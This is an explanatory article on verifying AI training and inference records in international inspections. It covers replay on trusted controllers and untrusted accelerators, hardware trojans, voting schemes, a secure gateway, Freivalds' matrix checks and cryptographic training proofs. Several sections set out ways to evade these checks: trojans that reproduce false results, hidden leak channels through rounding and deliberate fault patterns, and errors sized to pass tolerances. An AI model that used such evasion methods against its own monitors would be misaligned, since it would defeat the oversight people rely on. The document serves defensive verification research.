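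A chip simple enough for one side to check thoroughly is too slow to replay a large model. Cankaya therefore divides each party's cluster into a small controller, called the instructor, and a fast accelerator, called the executor. The controller checks hashes, selects inputs and compares results. The owner has to trust the controller, but the accelerator can be an ordinary, untrusted commercial product.

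The controller gives the accelerator the inputs to the computation but withholds the declared result. For training, the inputs would be the starting checkpoint, the batches and the code. The accelerator returns its own result, and the controller compares it with the declared one. According to Cankaya, an altered accelerator then cannot copy the declared result, "so the only way to pass is to compute correctly".

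That claim holds for a simple trojan that copies the answer, but not in general. The accelerator only has to match the record, and one that shares a trojan with the original chips would reproduce their false result without seeing it.

An accelerator could also pass the replay check by repeating the computation the state actually ran instead of the one it declared. A hidden message containing a whole checkpoint would be enormous, but instructions for recreating it could be very short. If the state had secretly used a different learning rate (the size of each training adjustment), a few bytes in the data could specify that rate, and a hidden program could use it to recreate the recorded checkpoint from the inputs it had legitimately received. This attack needs a trojan that gives the hidden program control of the accelerator, and nobody appears to have demonstrated it. An unaltered accelerator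 in another cluster would expose the attack, because it would follow the declared instructions and produce a different checkpoint.

The controller can keep declared results out of the accelerator's memory by replaying the segments in order or clearing the memory between them. Cankaya describes how to confirm that a machine has cleared its memory by filling it with random data and then requesting randomly chosen parts of that data. This would take tens of minutes for a group of servers, or hours if it included their internal drives. A trojan with a little storage that the designer had not declared could still keep a short message, though not a whole checkpoint.

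TrustGuard, a design by Zhang, Ghosh and colleagues at Princeton University, uses a simple trusted chip in a similar way. The chip, called the Sentry, controls all communication between a complex processor and the outside. According to Cankaya, the Sentry repeats the processor's arithmetic before releasing any output, and a prototype needed only 3,543 lines of hardware description code. The same method would not work directly for an accelerator, because a chip that repeated all of the accelerator's arithmetic would have to be about as powerful as the accelerator. Algebraic checks could reduce the amount of arithmetic the trusted chip has to do.

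### Matched chips and different makes

The choice of accelerator for the inspector's cluster affects both how closely the results should match and which trojans a replay can expose:

| Inspector's replay hardware | Match with an honest record | Trojan in the original chips |
|---|---|---|
| Same chip model | Exact, if the software fixes the order of arithmetic and the state logs its settings | May act in the replay too, so the false result matches |
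| Different make with ordinary software | Approximate, so the parties need a tolerance | Replay exposes it if it changes the result by more than the tolerance |
| Different make with a shared arithmetic library | Exact, if the original run also used the library | Replay exposes any change to the result |
| Ordinary processor that imitates the original chip | Exact in published inference tests, but slow | Replay exposes any change to the result, if the imitation includes only the chip's normal arithmetic |

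The imitation software that Cankaya tested reproduced an accelerator running Qwen3 4B, a language model with about 4 billion weights. Cankaya calls the software a proof of concept and has not optimised its speed. Nobody appears to have used such software to reproduce a full training step on a large model.

An inspector could combine the methods by checking thousands of records quickly on matched accelerators, then rechecking a random few hundred by slower imitation. Rechecking 300 records would very probably expose a shared trojan that had changed 1 per cent of them, but would have only a 26 per cent chance of exposing one that had changed 0.1 per cent.

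If the clusters use different makes of chip and accept results within a tolerance, rounding differences could make one cluster pass an honest result near the limit and another reject it. The parties would need a rule for borderline results, such as repeating the computation with imitation software.

### Voting among untrusted processors

Computer scientists have long used redundant machines to cope with faults, and some have adapted this approach to hardware trojans. *SAFER PATH*, a 2012 paper by Beaumont, Hopkins and Newby, describes a system in which untrusted processors run the same program and a small trusted circuit compares their attempts to read or write memory. The three worked for Australia's military research organisation, which wanted to use commercial chips without having to prove them free of trojans.

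The prototype had 30 processors in ten groups of three. If at least two processors in a group requested the same memory operation, the trusted circuit allowed it. If all three requests differed, the circuit reset the processors in that group. The circuit needed 1,096 of the FPGA's basic logic units, compared with 2,516 for a single processor.

To protect secrets, the system also moved the program from one group to another as it ran. In a test with a 128-bit encryption key, no processor had access to more than 32 bits of the key at a time. Moving the program made it about 2.3 times slower, although voting alone did not slow it down. Splitting up a replay this way would be harder, because each accelerator needs a large share of the model to do useful work.

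When the team made one processor misbehave, the program continued correctly. When they altered two processors in the same way, the pair outvoted the unaltered one and the prototype carried out the wrong operation. The prototype's processors were identical copies on one FPGA, so the experiment tested the voting but not the protection that different designs would provide.

Beaumont, Hopkins and Newby (2013), in *Hardware Trojan Resistant Computation using Heterogeneous COTS Processors*, replaced the identical processors with three different designs. They explained that variants of one processor are hard to obtain because the design teams, software and factories must all be sufficiently independent. The system compared only the processors' use of shared memory and devices, since their internal instructions differed. A search for prime numbers took 1,436 seconds, compared with 732 on the slowest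 processor alone. All three designs were still on one FPGA. They acknowledged that the output reflects the processors' collective behaviour and is "not necessarily correct".

Majority voting would be risky for an inspector. The inspected state's cluster can be expected to support its declaration, so a false verdict would need only one more vote. If the inspector's and the third party's clusters each had an independent 10 per cent chance of containing a trojan that also supported it, the chance of a false majority would be

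1 − 0.9<sup>2</sup> = 19 per cent.

If all three have to agree, both of the other clusters must contain such a trojan, and the chance falls to 0.1<sup>2</sup>, or 1 per cent. But Cankaya's rule also lets any one cluster block a verdict, so an inspector has to treat a blocked check as unresolved and never as a pass.

### Shared suppliers

The 1 per cent figure depends on the clusters failing independently. Suppose there is also a 2 per cent chance that a part common to the inspector's and the third party's clusters contains a trojan that corrupts both. The chance of a false acceptance then rises to

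0.02 + 0.98 × 0.01 ≈ 3 per cent.

Most of the risk now comes from the shared part. Cankaya accordingly wants independently sourced components and as little common code as possible.

Fully independent accelerators are hard to find. *If you can't trust, then verify* notes that a handful of factories, mostly TSMC's, make nearly all of the most advanced chips, and that a single Dutch company, ASML, supplies the machines that print them. The post counts this concentration as an advantage because it makes chips easier to track, but it is a disadvantage for redundancy. A third country would have trouble finding a fast accelerator that did not depend on American or Chinese industry.

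Sharing a foundry is less dangerous if the accelerators have different designs. To cause a false acceptance, the foundry would need to add a different trojan to each design and make both produce the same false checkpoint. Shared software could do this more easily. Controllers are also more vulnerable than accelerators, because two corrupt controllers only have to output "pass". But controllers can be simple chips from older factories, so each side has a better chance of making its own.

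### The secure gateway

The clusters can check only the records they receive, and the inspected state might try to leave some out. To prevent this, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya et al., ICML 2026) describes a device called the Secure Gateway, with built-in taps that hash traffic. The inspector would receive the hashes, and the state would keep the traffic for later checks.

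The gateway also removes places where the state could hide messages. Network packets carry labels that computers normally choose freely, such as port numbers, and these choices could encode information. The gateway replaces them with random numbers that neither side controls. The inspected state's device picks a number *a*, the inspector's device picks *b*, and each commits to its choice before seeing the other's. They then combine the numbers bit by bit:

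*r* = *a* ⊕ *b*,

where ⊕ gives 1 if the two bits differ and 0 if they are equal. If either number is random, so is the result. The gateway also holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, so their timing carries much less information.

An inspector could recover a very short record from its hash by hashing every likely text and looking for a match. The paper estimates that one specialised chip could identify a meaningful passage of fewer than seven tokens this way in under a month. Hashing many packets together prevents this.

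The largest remaining leak is in the AI model's answers. If a replay tolerates small rounding differences, the state can use those differences to hide about 0.1 bits in each token. A data centre with 200,000 accelerators, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, could then leak 40 million bits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. Exact replay would close this channel. Faked hardware failures would leak only about 1,000 bits a day, by the paper's estimate.

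Nobody has built the gateway yet, although companies already sell most of its parts. The gateway mostly cannot observe training, so to check training the inspector would also need taps inside the building or checkpoints that the state itself commits to.

### How many records to check

The sampling formula for training segments also applies to records of traffic. The gateway paper gives the example of 3,200 random challenges when 0.1 per cent of the records are false. The chance of choosing at least one false record is

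1 − (1 − 0.001)<sup>3,200</sup> ≈ 96 per cent,

however much traffic the data centre handles. *If you can't trust, then verify* gives a convenient rule for an inspection that finds nothing wrong: after *n* clean checks, the inspector can be 95 per cent confident that less than 3/*n* of the records are false. For 3,200 checks, that is just under 0.1 per cent.

Both calculations assume that every false record is in the pool, that the state cannot predict the inspector's choices, and that a replay always exposes a false record. The table shows the effect of relaxing the last assumption:

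| Chance that a replay exposes a false record | Chance of detection with 3,200 checks | Checks needed for 96 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 96% | 3,200 |
| 50% | 80% | 6,400 |
| 10% | 27% | 32,000 |
| 0% | 0% | No number is enough |

A trojan common to the original and replay chips belongs in the bottom row.

A commenter on Cankaya's post on the forum LessWrong suspected that the state would have too much control over the sampling, the grouping of records and the allowance for faults. In Cankaya's design, the inspector chooses the records, and both sides agree on a fixed grouping in advance. The state writes the descriptions of the records, but the clusters check them before reaching a verdict. The allowance for faults is a more serious weakness.

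### Leaks through deliberate faults

The inspector's cluster can leak information by deliberately giving a wrong answer. The other clusters disagree with it, so no verdict leaves the room, and the inspector notices that it is missing. Cankaya counts this as a leak of one bit per event and suggests that the parties agree on a maximum fault rate and investigate if faults exceed it.

Even a low maximum allows a larger leak than this count suggests, because the inspector also learns which challenges failed. With 3,200 challenges and at most three faults, about 5.5 billion patterns of failure are possible. A malicious cluster could therefore leak 32 bits per inspection, or a 128-bit encryption key in four inspections.

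The parties could prevent most of this by releasing a single verdict for the whole batch of 3,200 records, so that the inspector would learn only whether the batch had passed. But one accidental fault would then delay the entire batch until the parties had repeated the affected check inside the room.

### Telling errors from cheating

A mismatch does not show who or what caused it. The pattern of results narrows down the possibilities:

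| Result | Possible causes |
|---|---|
| The state cannot supply a record that fits its hash | Deliberate withholding or damaged storage; Cankaya treats either as a failed challenge |
| The mismatch disappears when the same cluster repeats the replay | A temporary fault during the replay |
| All the clusters get the same result, but it differs from the record | A false declaration, wrong settings in the log or a hardware error in the original run |
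| Only the inspector's cluster contradicts the record | A fault or trojan in that cluster, or a trojan that the other clusters share with the original chips |

Repeating a replay cannot settle every disagreement. If an accelerator made an unnoticed error during the original run, the error is part of the record, and machines that work correctly will produce a different result every time. If only the inspector's cluster disagrees, the other machines may share a trojan, and a majority vote could accept their wrong result. The inspector should instead repeat the check on a different make of chip or with software that emulates the chip.

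Cankaya relies on deterrence, using a model by the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell of an adversary who wants to avoid being caught. If *d* is the chance of detection, *C* the cost of getting caught and *G* the gain from cheating, cheating does not pay when

*dC* > *G*.

Several LessWrong readers objected that this works only if an alarm is good evidence of cheating. One argued that a state could keep its violations within the normal rate of false alarms until inspectors learned to ignore the alarms. If other governments accept only half of true alarms as proof, *d* is effectively halved.

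The objection is strongest against another part of Cankaya's system, in which AI programs judge whether a model's use was acceptable. An exact replay compares numbers, so it should produce fewer false alarms. But even a low error rate matters over thousands of checks. If hardware errors spoiled one record in 10,000 in the original run, an honest state would have a 27 per cent chance of at least one lasting mismatch in 3,200 checks.

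If the inspector waited for three mismatches before accusing a state, the chance of accusing an honest one would fall to about 0.4 per cent. The chance of catching a state that had falsified 0.1 per cent of its records would also fall, from 96 to about 62 per cent. Doubling the number of checks to about 6,600 would bring the chance of catching it back to 96 per cent, but would raise the chance of a false accusation to about 3 per cent.

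Cankaya wants the parties to test the system for typical errors and agree beforehand on a series of increasingly detailed investigations, but does not specify the procedure. *If you can't trust, then verify* suggests that a neutral third party's computer could judge the disputed record inside the room, or a team of experts could come to examine it. The experts would be more useful if the fault occurred in the original run, because they could test the chips used for it. They might still be unable to tell a rare fault from a trojan with a rare trigger.

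### Objections about training and hidden data centres

Another LessWrong reader argued that exact replay requires every part of the software to be repeatable, including the mathematical libraries, communication between chips and data handling, and that an update to any part could break the replay. The reader expected the extra work to drive developers to unmonitored computers. Cankaya replied that common inference software already gives identical results under fixed conditions, and that the inference code for DeepSeek's V4 model is fully deterministic. The reader accepted this for inference but not for training.

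The same reader said that inspectors have no way to recheck a sample of training with little computation, because each step depends on the previous one. Checkpoints partly solve this problem, since a replay can start from any saved state, but repeating even one step can still take a lot of computation. If 100,000 accelerators take 10 seconds for each training step, a rack of 72 similar accelerators would need at least 3.9 hours to repeat one step and about 1.4 years to repeat 3,200. Three racks may be enough to check inference, but the largest training runs would need a room with many more racks or smaller units of work.

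*If you can't trust, then verify* suggests one way to make the units smaller. In some newer training methods, groups of computers each train on their own share of the data and combine their results only occasionally. An inspector could replay one group's work without repeating the whole run. The post presents this as speculation, and the replay would still require repeatable arithmetic. In the LessWrong discussion, Cankaya said it probably makes sense to start with inference and to rely on audits of finished models until methods for verifying training are ready.

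Other readers pointed out that a state could train a forbidden model in a data centre the inspector didn't know about. Cankaya agreed that this is a very important problem but left it outside the design, and expects the solution to be more political than technical. Without reliable tracking of chips, an inspector could confirm every record from the declared data centres and still miss the forbidden run.

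## Checking an accelerator's arithmetic on a slower trusted processor

An accelerator that shares a trojan with the original training chips can confirm a false record, and imitating the chip on an ordinary processor is slow. Instead, an untrusted accelerator can do the work while a slower processor that the inspector trusts checks its answers. This is practical because most of the arithmetic in training is multiplying matrices (rectangular tables of numbers), and checking a matrix product is much faster than computing it. The check tests the accelerator's answer against the rules of arithmetic instead of the state's record, so it would detect a product that a shared trojan had changed.

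### Freivalds' test

Rūsiņš Freivalds published the method in 1977. Suppose that an accelerator receives two matrices *A* and *B*, each with *n* rows and *n* columns, and returns a matrix *C* as their product. The trusted processor draws a list *r* of *n* random numbers, each 0 or 1, and checks whether

*A*(*Br*) = *Cr*.

It multiplies *B* by *r* first and then *A* by the result, so it never multiplies two full matrices. A correct *C* always passes.

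A wrong *C* passes at most half the time, and *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) gives a short proof. Let *D* = *AB* − *C*. The test passes only if every entry of *Dr* is zero. If *C* is wrong, *D* has at least one entry *D<sub>ij</sub>* that is not zero, and entry *i* of *Dr* is

*D<sub>ij</sub>r<sub>j</sub>* + (terms that depend on the rest of *r*).

Changing *r<sub>j</sub>* from 0 to 1 changes this sum by *D<sub>ij</sub>*, whatever the other entries of *r* are. The sum can therefore be zero for at most one of the two values, so the chance of passing is at most 1/2. With *k* independent lists, the chance is at most 2<sup>−*k*</sup>, or less than one in a million for 20 lists.

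For example, let *A* have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and *B* the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the accelerator returns 51 instead of 50. If *r* is (1, 0), both sides of the test equal (19, 43), so the test misses the error. If *r* is (0, 1), the left side is (22, 50) and the right side is (22, 51), so the mismatch exposes the error. Two of the four possible lists expose this error.

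The processor can also draw the numbers in *r* from a larger set. *Slalom* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2018) uses about a million possible values, so a wrong product has at most about a one-in-a-million chance of passing a single trial. In either version, the accelerator must return *C* before it has access to *r*, because a trojan with earlier access could choose errors that cancel out. *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (2026) therefore freezes the matrices and the claimed product before the check.

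### Arithmetic and data traffic

For *n* = 16,384, computing the product takes 2*n*<sup>3</sup>, or about 8.8 trillion, additions and multiplications. One trial of the test multiplies a matrix by a list three times, which takes 6*n*<sup>2</sup>, or about 1.6 billion. Computing the product therefore takes *n*/3, or nearly 5,500, times as many operations as one trial, and about 270 times as many as twenty trials.

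The test saves less time than the count of operations suggests. In *Kernel Contracts*, Veit (2026) ran it on an H100 with ten lists and 32-bit numbers. At *n* = 16,384 it took 1.06 per cent as long as the product, about six times what the operation count would suggest, because the chip spends much of the check waiting for data from memory. At *n* = 1,024 the check took longer than the product. The test also saves nothing when a matrix multiplies a single list of numbers (*Maverick*, 2026), so it suits training, which processes many tokens together, better than it suits a model answering one user.

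Veit's checks ran on the same chip as the products. A separate trusted processor would first have to receive the three matrices, which take up 1.6 gigabytes at two bytes per number. Sending them over a 100-gigabit-per-second cable would take about 130 milliseconds. An H100 working at 40 per cent of its maximum speed would finish the product in about 22 milliseconds, and a processor that performs 100 billion operations a second could do one trial in 16 milliseconds. If the matrices for every product had to cross that cable, the accelerator would be idle more than four-fifths of the time.

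Memory can be a bottleneck even inside the accelerator. *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (2026) notes that matrices of this size are far larger than the H100's 50-megabyte cache, even at one byte per number, so a later check has to read them from main memory again.

The inspector could reduce the traffic by checking a random sample of the products, or could place the trusted processor beside the accelerator and link them with a much faster connection. For sampling to work, the accelerator would have to send a hash of every matrix before the processor chose which products to check. Checking 1 per cent of the products cuts the traffic to about 1 per cent of what it was, but a trojan that alters a single product then has a 99 per cent chance of escaping detection.

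### One layer of a training step

A linear layer multiplies a matrix of inputs *X*, with one row per token, by a matrix of weights *W*. Training later works backwards through the model and produces a matrix *G*, which gives the effect of each of the layer's outputs on the loss. The accelerator then computes two more products, one to adjust the weights and one to pass back to the previous layer. In the table, a raised T swaps a matrix's rows and columns, and *r*, *s* and *t* are separate random lists.

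| Product | Use | Check |
|---|---|---|
| *Y* = *XW* | The layer's output | *X*(*Wr*) = *Yr* |
| *M* = *X*<sup>T</sup>*G* | Adjusting the weights | *X*<sup>T</sup>(*Gs*) = *Ms* |
| *H* = *GW*<sup>T</sup> | Passing the effect on the loss to the previous layer | *G*(*W*<sup>T</sup>*t*) = *Ht* |

With 16,384 tokens and a 16,384 by 16,384 weight matrix, the three products take about 26 trillion operations, and one trial of each check takes about 5 billion in total.

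The trusted processor has to do the rest of the work itself or check it another way. That work includes the non-linear functions between layers, the loss, the optimizer's update to the weights and the hashes of the checkpoints. The processor also has to confirm that the output it has just checked is the one the next layer receives, since otherwise a trojan could return a correct product for checking and pass a different one to the next layer.

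These tasks are a small part of the arithmetic. Tramèr and Boneh found that non-linear functions made up about 1.5 per cent of the computation when VGG16, an image classifier, ran on a single processor thread. The update is demanding mainly because of the memory it uses. Adam, a common optimizer, keeps two running averages for each weight. At four bytes per number, the weights and averages of a 70-billion-weight model take up 840 gigabytes, which the processor would have to read and rewrite at every step.

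*Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) describes a similar division of labour for private training. A trusted execution environment (or enclave), a protected part of a processor, keeps the optimizer's state and updates the weights. An untrusted GPU calculates the gradients (the directions in which to adjust the weights), and the enclave recomputes some of them at steps it chooses secretly.

Attention, the part of a language model that relates tokens to one another, is harder to check. Its matrices are often only about 128 numbers wide, so the test reduces the computation by a factor of roughly 100 instead of thousands. Attention also needs a non-linear function for every pair of tokens. *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (2026) leaves that function on the GPU and sends the enclave only the intermediate results it needs for checking.

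### What rounding can hide

Freivalds' proof assumes exact arithmetic. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026), which proposes using the test to check work done on GPUs, notes that the test is exact for integers modulo a chosen prime. Accelerators normally train with floating-point numbers, which are rounded, so *A*(*Br*) and *Cr* differ slightly even when the product is correct. The trusted processor therefore has to accept any difference below a tolerance.

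Yao, Su and colleagues (2025), in *TAO*, give a standard bound on the rounding error in a sum of *n* numbers. If *ŝ* is the computed sum, *s* the exact one and *u* the largest relative error in a single rounding, then

|*ŝ* − *s*| ≤ [(*n* − 1)*u* / (1 − (*n* − 1)*u*)] Σ|*x<sub>i</sub>*|.

For 32-bit numbers, *u* is about 6 × 10<sup>−8</sup>, so with 16,384 terms the bound is about 0.1 per cent of the sum of their absolute values. If the rounding errors are random and partly cancel, a bound of about 0.003 per cent holds with high probability. Each rounding to bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in training, can change a number by up to about 0.4 per cent.

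A tolerance can hide either one noticeable error or a great many tiny ones. Suppose that the processor accepts a product if the length of *A*(*Br*) − *Cr* is less than τ, and that the entries of *r* are randomly +1 or −1. On average,

‖*Dr*‖² = Σ *D<sub>ij</sub>*²,

where the sum covers every entry of *D*. Apart from ordinary rounding, the product can therefore pass if one entry is wrong by almost τ, or if all 268 million are wrong by almost τ/16,384. Extra trials do not help. Veit tested 20 lists at a time and found that the check never caught single errors half the size of the threshold, but always caught those at least 1.5 times its size.

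Whether such errors are useful to an attacker depends on the tolerance. Yao and colleagues tried to change a model's prediction by making small changes throughout its calculations. When they allowed the worst-case rounding error at each operation, the attack worked in up to 12.6 per cent of attempts on the language model Qwen3-8B. The tighter statistical bound reduced this to 2.4 per cent. No attack succeeded under limits based on differences they measured between four Nvidia GPUs, even when they tripled those limits.

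Those tests used 32-bit inference. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers both inference and fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). With bfloat16, harmful changes to a model's intermediate values could be as small as normal rounding differences. Harmful changes to the weights had to be orders of magnitude larger, so a replay should detect them more easily.

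Neither team appears to have tested how small errors build up over a long training run. Random rounding errors of size *e* add up to only about 100*e* after 10,000 steps, because many of them cancel. An attacker who could push every error in the same direction could make them add up to 10,000*e*.

*Self-Verifying Measurement Records* (2026) sets the tolerance at three times the error measured on the device. If an inspector used this rule on a rival's accelerator, it would reward the designer for making the chip less accurate. Veit recommends calculating the tolerance from the number format and the operation instead of from measurements of the chip being tested.

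Another way to deal with rounding is to recompute a few entries exactly, using the accelerator's own rounding rules. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang suggest checking 4,605 random entries of a matrix product. If at least 1 per cent of the entries are wrong, the chance of missing them all is about 10<sup>−20</sup>, however small the errors. But if only one entry in a million is wrong, the chance of finding one is about 0.5 per cent. Freivalds' test can expose one large error among millions of correct entries, so an inspector who used both would mainly miss small errors in a small share of the entries.

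*Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (Das, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a theoretical way to stop small allowances for rounding from adding up. In this protocol, the checker works through a calculation layer by layer, from the output back to the input, and both sides may round. The tolerances are chosen in advance so that a large error in the output almost certainly stays above the tolerance at every later check. The precision that the paper proves is sufficient grows roughly in proportion to the number of layers, so the protocol could require a lot of computation for a long series of training steps.

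### Slalom and verifiable chips

Slalom was an early demonstration of Freivalds' test on neural networks. Tramèr and Boneh ran the trusted part in an enclave on an Intel desktop processor and sent the linear layers to an Nvidia GPU. They converted weights and inputs to whole numbers so that the test would be exact, which lowered the networks' accuracy by less than 0.5 per cent. For a 50-layer network, the enclave had less than a 1 in 22 billion chance of accepting a wrong answer from the GPU.

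The system classified images 6 to 20 times as fast as the enclave could on its own. Checking a single product of matrices with up to 2,048 rows was only four to eight times as fast as computing it, although the difference in the number of operations is much larger. The larger gain for VGG16 came partly from preparing the random checks in advance, which let the enclave store 36 megabytes instead of 550. The two processors still had to exchange more than 50 megabytes of data per image.

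Tramèr and Boneh left training as an open problem. Weights vary more in size during training, which makes them harder to convert to whole numbers. They also change at every step, so the enclave cannot reuse checks it prepared for old weights.

Jin and colleagues checked training with an enclave by recomputing small blocks of it instead of using Freivalds' test. Each block covers a few layers over a few steps, so a check can be much smaller than a full training step. For a model with 14 billion weights, recording the data needed for these checks made training 11 to 28 per cent slower, and the enclave took between 30 seconds and two minutes to check each block. The training provider had to store 179 to 304 gigabytes for every 2,048 training examples.

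*Verifiable ASICs* (Wahby, Howald and colleagues, 2016) proposes a defense against hardware trojans in which a chip from an old but trusted foundry checks one from an advanced, untrusted foundry. (An ASIC is a chip designed for one application.) In the paper's design, Zebra, the fast chip returns a result and then responds to random queries about each layer of the calculation. If the result is wrong, the chip's responses will almost certainly contradict one another, the input or the output. The guarantee covers any kind of trojan, so nobody has to know what the foundry changed.

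With a 350-nanometre checker and a 7-nanometre fast chip, Zebra did two to three times better than running the whole calculation on the trusted chip for large number-theoretic transforms, which are used in signal processing and cryptography. In the largest example, computation used about 17,000 microjoules on the checker and about 150 on the fast chip. These figures come from simulations and modelling, not manufactured chips.

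Zebra was more efficient than running the calculation directly on the trusted chip only when that chip's technology was more than a decade behind and the calculation was large and suited to exact arithmetic. America's accredited 12-nanometre process is only about five years behind the one used for the H100. Even when Zebra met those conditions, it used orders of magnitude more resources than running the calculation unchecked on the fast chip. Freivalds' test needs less computation for matrix products because the accelerator supplies only the product, with no additional proof.

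### Cryptographic proofs of training

A cryptographic proof could spare the inspector from replaying the training. The inspected state would use its own machines to prove that a committed checkpoint followed from the committed data and code, and the inspector would check the proof on a small trusted computer. A trojan in the state's accelerators would not help the state prove something false. If the proof is zero-knowledge, the inspector learns only that the statement is true, so the weights and data stay secret.

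Producing these proofs is still very slow for training. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) says that training is harder to prove than inference because it is long, often random, and each step depends on earlier ones. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kaizen, a 2024 system, takes about 15 minutes per training iteration for a small image classifier, so 100,000 iterations would take nearly three years. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues describe VeriLoRA, which proves a fine-tuning step that changes only a small share of a model's parameters.

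| System | What it proves | Largest model | Cost | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | Full training iterations | VGG-11, an image classifier | 15 minutes per iteration | Demonstrated |
| VeriLoRA | One step of limited fine-tuning | 13 billion weights | About 250 seconds | Demonstrated |
| zkLLMPoT | A finished model's score on chosen data | 13 billion weights | 131 seconds for the main operations | Components demonstrated |
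| Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' design | Sampled parts of full training | 405 billion weights | 2–10% added to the cost of training | Projected |

At VeriLoRA's speed, proving 300 sampled steps would take about 21 hours, which is reasonable for an inspection. But that figure is for steps that each process one small batch and leave most of the model's weights fixed. Like the other demonstrated systems, VeriLoRA proves a whole-number version of the calculation, whereas accelerators normally train with rounded fractions.

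To avoid the computation that training proofs require, Liang and colleagues have the developer prove the finished model's score on test data. The developer first commits to the model, and the auditor then chooses the data. Checking the proof takes less than half a second. Such a proof could help enforce a limit on what a model can do, but it would not reveal how much computation went into training it.

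The projected overhead of 2 to 10 per cent can't be compared directly with the earlier estimate, reported by Baker and colleagues, that proofs would make training about 500,000 times as expensive. The new figure covers making training exactly repeatable and recording hashes as it runs. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues count the proofs separately and expect them to use a fraction of a per cent of the training budget, because they would cover only samples. The largest part of the overhead is for repeatability, which added 1.6 to 8.2 per cent in tests with a 7-billion-weight model on eight H100s.

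They estimate that a deployable proof of concept would take about three years, and they list 13 open problems. One is to prove the backward pass of a model with at least a million parameters, which they say nobody has done. They presumably mean a proof that accounts for the accelerator's own rounding, since they also cite a system using whole-number arithmetic that handled models with tens of millions of parameters. The proof system would also need the rounding rules of each type of accelerator. The first version would not cover reinforcement learning or models that divide their work among "experts", both important in current AI development.

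### Leaks, refusals and the trusted chip

An accelerator can return correct products and still leak secrets through the timing of its answers, or through rounding errors if the check allows them. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes a separate limit on leaks from data centres. Inspectors would measure how well a permitted computation predicts the outgoing data, since only the unpredictable part can carry results from undeclared work. A replay would still have to happen in a sealed room.

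The checks also cannot guarantee that an accelerator works. A trojan that cannot forge results undetected could still return obvious errors or stop the chip. The trusted processor could compute a disputed product itself, but at 100 billion operations a second the example with 16,384 rows would take 88 seconds instead of 22 milliseconds. That delay is acceptable for a few disputes but not for a whole training step. Wahby and colleagues suggest that the trusted side may need a kill switch for a chip that gives wrong answers or refuses to respond.

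The check depends on the trusted processor, because a processor containing a trojan can approve any result. Jin and colleagues explicitly exclude a compromised enclave from their guarantees, and Tramèr and Boneh noted in 2018 that researchers had already found ways to extract secrets from Intel's enclaves. An inspector would do better with a simple processor that comes from a trusted foundry and runs only the checking program.

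The processor's random number generator needs particular care. Becker's dopant trojan made a generator's output predictable without making it look less random. If a similar trojan left fewer than 16,384 possible lists in the example above, the accelerator could in principle add an error that passed the test with all of them. The inspector can guard against this by bringing random numbers from a separate source and releasing them only after the accelerator has committed to its answer.
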